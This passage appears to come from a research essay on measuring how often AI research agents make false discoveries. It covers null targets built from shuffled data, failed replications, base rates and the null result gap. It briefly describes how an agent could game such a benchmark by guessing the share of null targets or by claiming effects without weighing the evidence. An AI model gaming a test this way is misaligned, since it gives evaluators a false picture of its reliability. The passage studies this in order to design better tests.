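The easiest null target to build is a dataset with the signal removed. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) took 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no research question, and shuffled every column separately so that no real relationship remained. GPT-5.2-Codex analyzed each original dataset and each shuffled version 100 times, rating its answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). In some prompts, the researchers insisted that the answer was yes, or that it was no.

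On five datasets, the agent consistently answered yes to the real data and gave clearly different answers to the noise. On five others, it leaned toward no. On the last, its average answer was 55.8, a weak yes, but its answers overlapped too much with those it gave to shuffled data. A user who ran the agent once might have accepted that yes. Rewolinski and colleagues also found that the agent's stated confidence poorly predicted how stable its conclusions were.

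Shuffled data are certain to contain no effect, but they may be unusually easy to recognize as null. Real dead ends have structure, and they often produce an early result that looks promising. *When AI Does Science* (2025), which checked an AI system's claims about radiation biology against randomly chosen gene sets, acknowledges a similar problem. Its random sets treat genes as interchangeable, although genes that work together are not independent. An agent could pass such tests and still make false claims when it is given dead ends that resemble real discoveries.

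### Claims that failed to replicate

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) uses more realistic failures. Nguyen and colleagues selected 39 published claims from the social and behavioral sciences that human teams had tried to replicate on new data. The teams wrote down their criteria for success beforehand, usually a significant effect in the original direction. By the paper's count, 20 claims met the criteria and 19 didn't. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), which introduces the benchmark, says that agents must show they can recognize when a result does not hold.

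The agent looks for suitable data, writes its own plan, runs the analysis on data the builders provide and decides whether the criteria are met. GPT-5 reached the human team's verdict on 77% of the claims, o3 on 67% and GPT-4o on 62%. GPT-5-mini matched it on 49%, slightly less than it would have by giving the same answer every time. All four models date from 2025 or earlier.

Nguyen and colleagues report averages over the two groups, not f itself, but GPT-5's scores narrow f to two possible values. The scores are impossible with groups of 20 and 19, but they exactly fit groups of 21 and 18, with 14 correct in the larger group and 16 in the smaller. GPT-5 therefore got either 2 of 18 (11%) or 7 of 21 (33%) of the failed replications wrong, depending on which group contains them. Publishing the two error rates separately would show which value is correct.

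Even then, the figure would measure a narrower skill than avoiding false claims in open research, because the agent starts with a specific claim and a test for it. A failed replication also doesn't prove that the original claim is false, because the new sample may have been too small, or the effect may exist in one population and not another. Still, ReplicatorBench shows that a benchmark can include failures with trustworthy records if someone has funded careful replications.

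### Showing that a direction is dead

A null target is only as reliable as the evidence that nobody could have made the direction work. Code that runs without errors isn't enough evidence of that. In one ReplicatorBench run, GPT-4o loaded the wrong file, which had nearly the right name, and the program finished normally but produced the wrong conclusion.

A null result is more credible if the same code detects an effect that is known to exist, which rules out many bugs. The experiment should also be large enough to detect the smallest gain anyone would care about. The claim should be limited, because no experiment can show that an idea never works. A researcher could claim, for example, that a training trick doesn't improve accuracy by more than half a point for models of a given size.

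Repeated failures are stronger evidence that a direction is not viable. If a competent team succeeds on half of viable directions, and 10% of directions are viable, a direction still has a 5% chance of being viable after one team fails and a 1.4% chance after three independent teams fail. If experts chose the direction because it looked promising, and half of such directions are viable, the chances are 33% and 11%, so the most realistic null targets are the hardest to confirm.

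Mistakes in these labels penalize careful agents most. Suppose 5% of the targets labeled null are viable, and an agent has s = 0.4 and f = 0.01. Its successes on the mislabeled targets will count as false, raising its measured false success rate to about 3%, three times the true figure.

### Stopping agents from guessing the mix

With null targets in the test, an agent can't safely report an effect every time, but it can still guess if the share of null targets is predictable. An agent that knows half the targets are null, for example, could answer "no effect" whenever the work gets difficult.

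Reporting s and f separately reveals this kind of guessing, which a single accuracy figure can hide. An agent that claims effects more readily, without looking at the evidence, raises both its score on viable targets (s) and its rate of false claims (f).

Wording is harder to control, because an agent could learn to tell null targets from proven ones if they come from different topics or have vaguer descriptions. It would help to use matched pairs, where the same question applies to two models or datasets but only one shows the effect. The Claude models' null result in *Lost in the Middle* could be one half of such a pair. The builders would also have to keep the items private and change the proportion of null targets each round.

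The mix of null and viable targets may affect f itself. An agent that often meets dead ends might check its work more carefully, so a rate measured on an even mix may not hold where nine in ten directions are dead ends. Matching a 10% base rate would mean running 300 null targets alongside about 33 viable ones. At $1,300 per run, the low end of the cost in Kirgis and colleagues' study, the null targets alone would cost $390,000 per agent. Tasks as short as FIRE-Bench's would cost far less.

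### Choosing targets when projects start

The most direct remedy is to choose projects when they start, before publication bias can affect the sample, and follow all of them regardless of outcome.

A test builder could draw 100 projects at random from pre-registrations, funded proposals or a laboratory's log, then wait for the outcomes. Suppose 15 produce a real result, 60 end in a sound null result and 25 end unclearly. The base rate is then between 15% and 40%, depending on the unclear cases. The 15 real results become proven targets and the 60 sound null results become null targets. Both sets come from the same source, so they should be similar in topic and difficulty. The builder also gets data on π, s and f from one set of projects.

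Parts of this design already exist in the randomly assigned projects that Si and colleagues studied and in the scientists' proposals in *Into the Unknown*, but neither includes a count of viable directions.

Even an incomplete log is useful. Andrews and Kasy point out that pre-registrations can reveal unpublished studies whose results remain unknown. A list of these studies would show how many are missing, which Andrews and Kasy's main methods can't do.

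A log of research projects would take months or years to complete, and it would need the cooperation of laboratories that have reasons to keep their failures private. People who know that the log will become public may also start recording a project only after the first encouraging experiment, which would again leave out projects that failed early. The base rate calculated from the log also may not apply to an agent's choices.

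Projects that agents run themselves avoid most of these problems, because software can record every idea, run and result, and a small experiment finishes in minutes. If developers published the complete log, the threshold for success and details of any human screening, they would provide evidence of how often the ideas agents choose to pursue succeed, though someone would still have to check the claimed successes.

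### The null result gap

Chauhan proposes a measure called the null result gap, which seems able to replace this kind of sampling. It is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share of those hypotheses that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan takes these shares to be 92% and 36%, which gives a gap of 56 percentage points. Rough estimates of the gap are 60 points for drug discovery and 35 for cancer biology.

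Both shares describe only published hypotheses, so the gap doesn't reflect what people tried and never published. Suppose researchers in each of two fields publish 100 hypotheses, present 92 as successful and are right about 36 of them. In the first field they tried 200 directions, 40 of them viable, and in the second they tried 2,000, 100 of them viable. The gap is 56 points in both fields, but π is 20% in the first and 5% in the second.

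The gap is more useful for estimating how many targets are wrong. If all 36 true hypotheses are among the 92 presented as successful, 61% of the claimed successes are false. A benchmark built from such a literature would have a very unreliable answer key. But the psychology figures shouldn't be applied to machine learning, and a failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false.

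Chauhan's proposed databases of null results would help rediscovery tests more. Each entry would record the hypothesis, the protocol, the outcome, the effect size with its uncertainty, and a link to any pre-registration. With those details, a test builder could judge whether a null result was sound enough to use as a null target.

### What is feasible now

The table ranks the remedies by how soon a test builder could use them.

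| Remedy | Possible now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside base rate | Report the yield for a range of π | A base rate for the agent's own choices |
| 2. Null targets | Build tens of items from shuffled data, sound null results and failed replications | Hundreds of confirmed dead ends in machine learning |
| 3. Sampling at the start | Publish complete logs of agents' projects | Outcomes for a random sample of human projects |
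| 4. Selection models | Rerun source experiments and record the uncertainty | Standard errors and enough published null results |
| 5. Inverse probability weighting | Adjust for peer review with ICLR's rejected papers | The chance that failed work gets written up |

Rescaling comes first only because it needs no new data. The range of yields it gives, from 2% to 17.6%, is too wide to settle many decisions. Weighting comes last because it needs publication probabilities, which must first come from a selection model or a registry.

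Adding a small set of null targets would make the most difference for the effort. With s = 0.4, π = 0.1 and no information about f, as few as 4% of an agent's claims might be true. If the agent made no false claims on thirty null targets, that minimum would rise to 31%. It would be only 17% if 5% of directions were viable (π = 0.05). Builders who add null targets will therefore still need complete project logs to estimate π.
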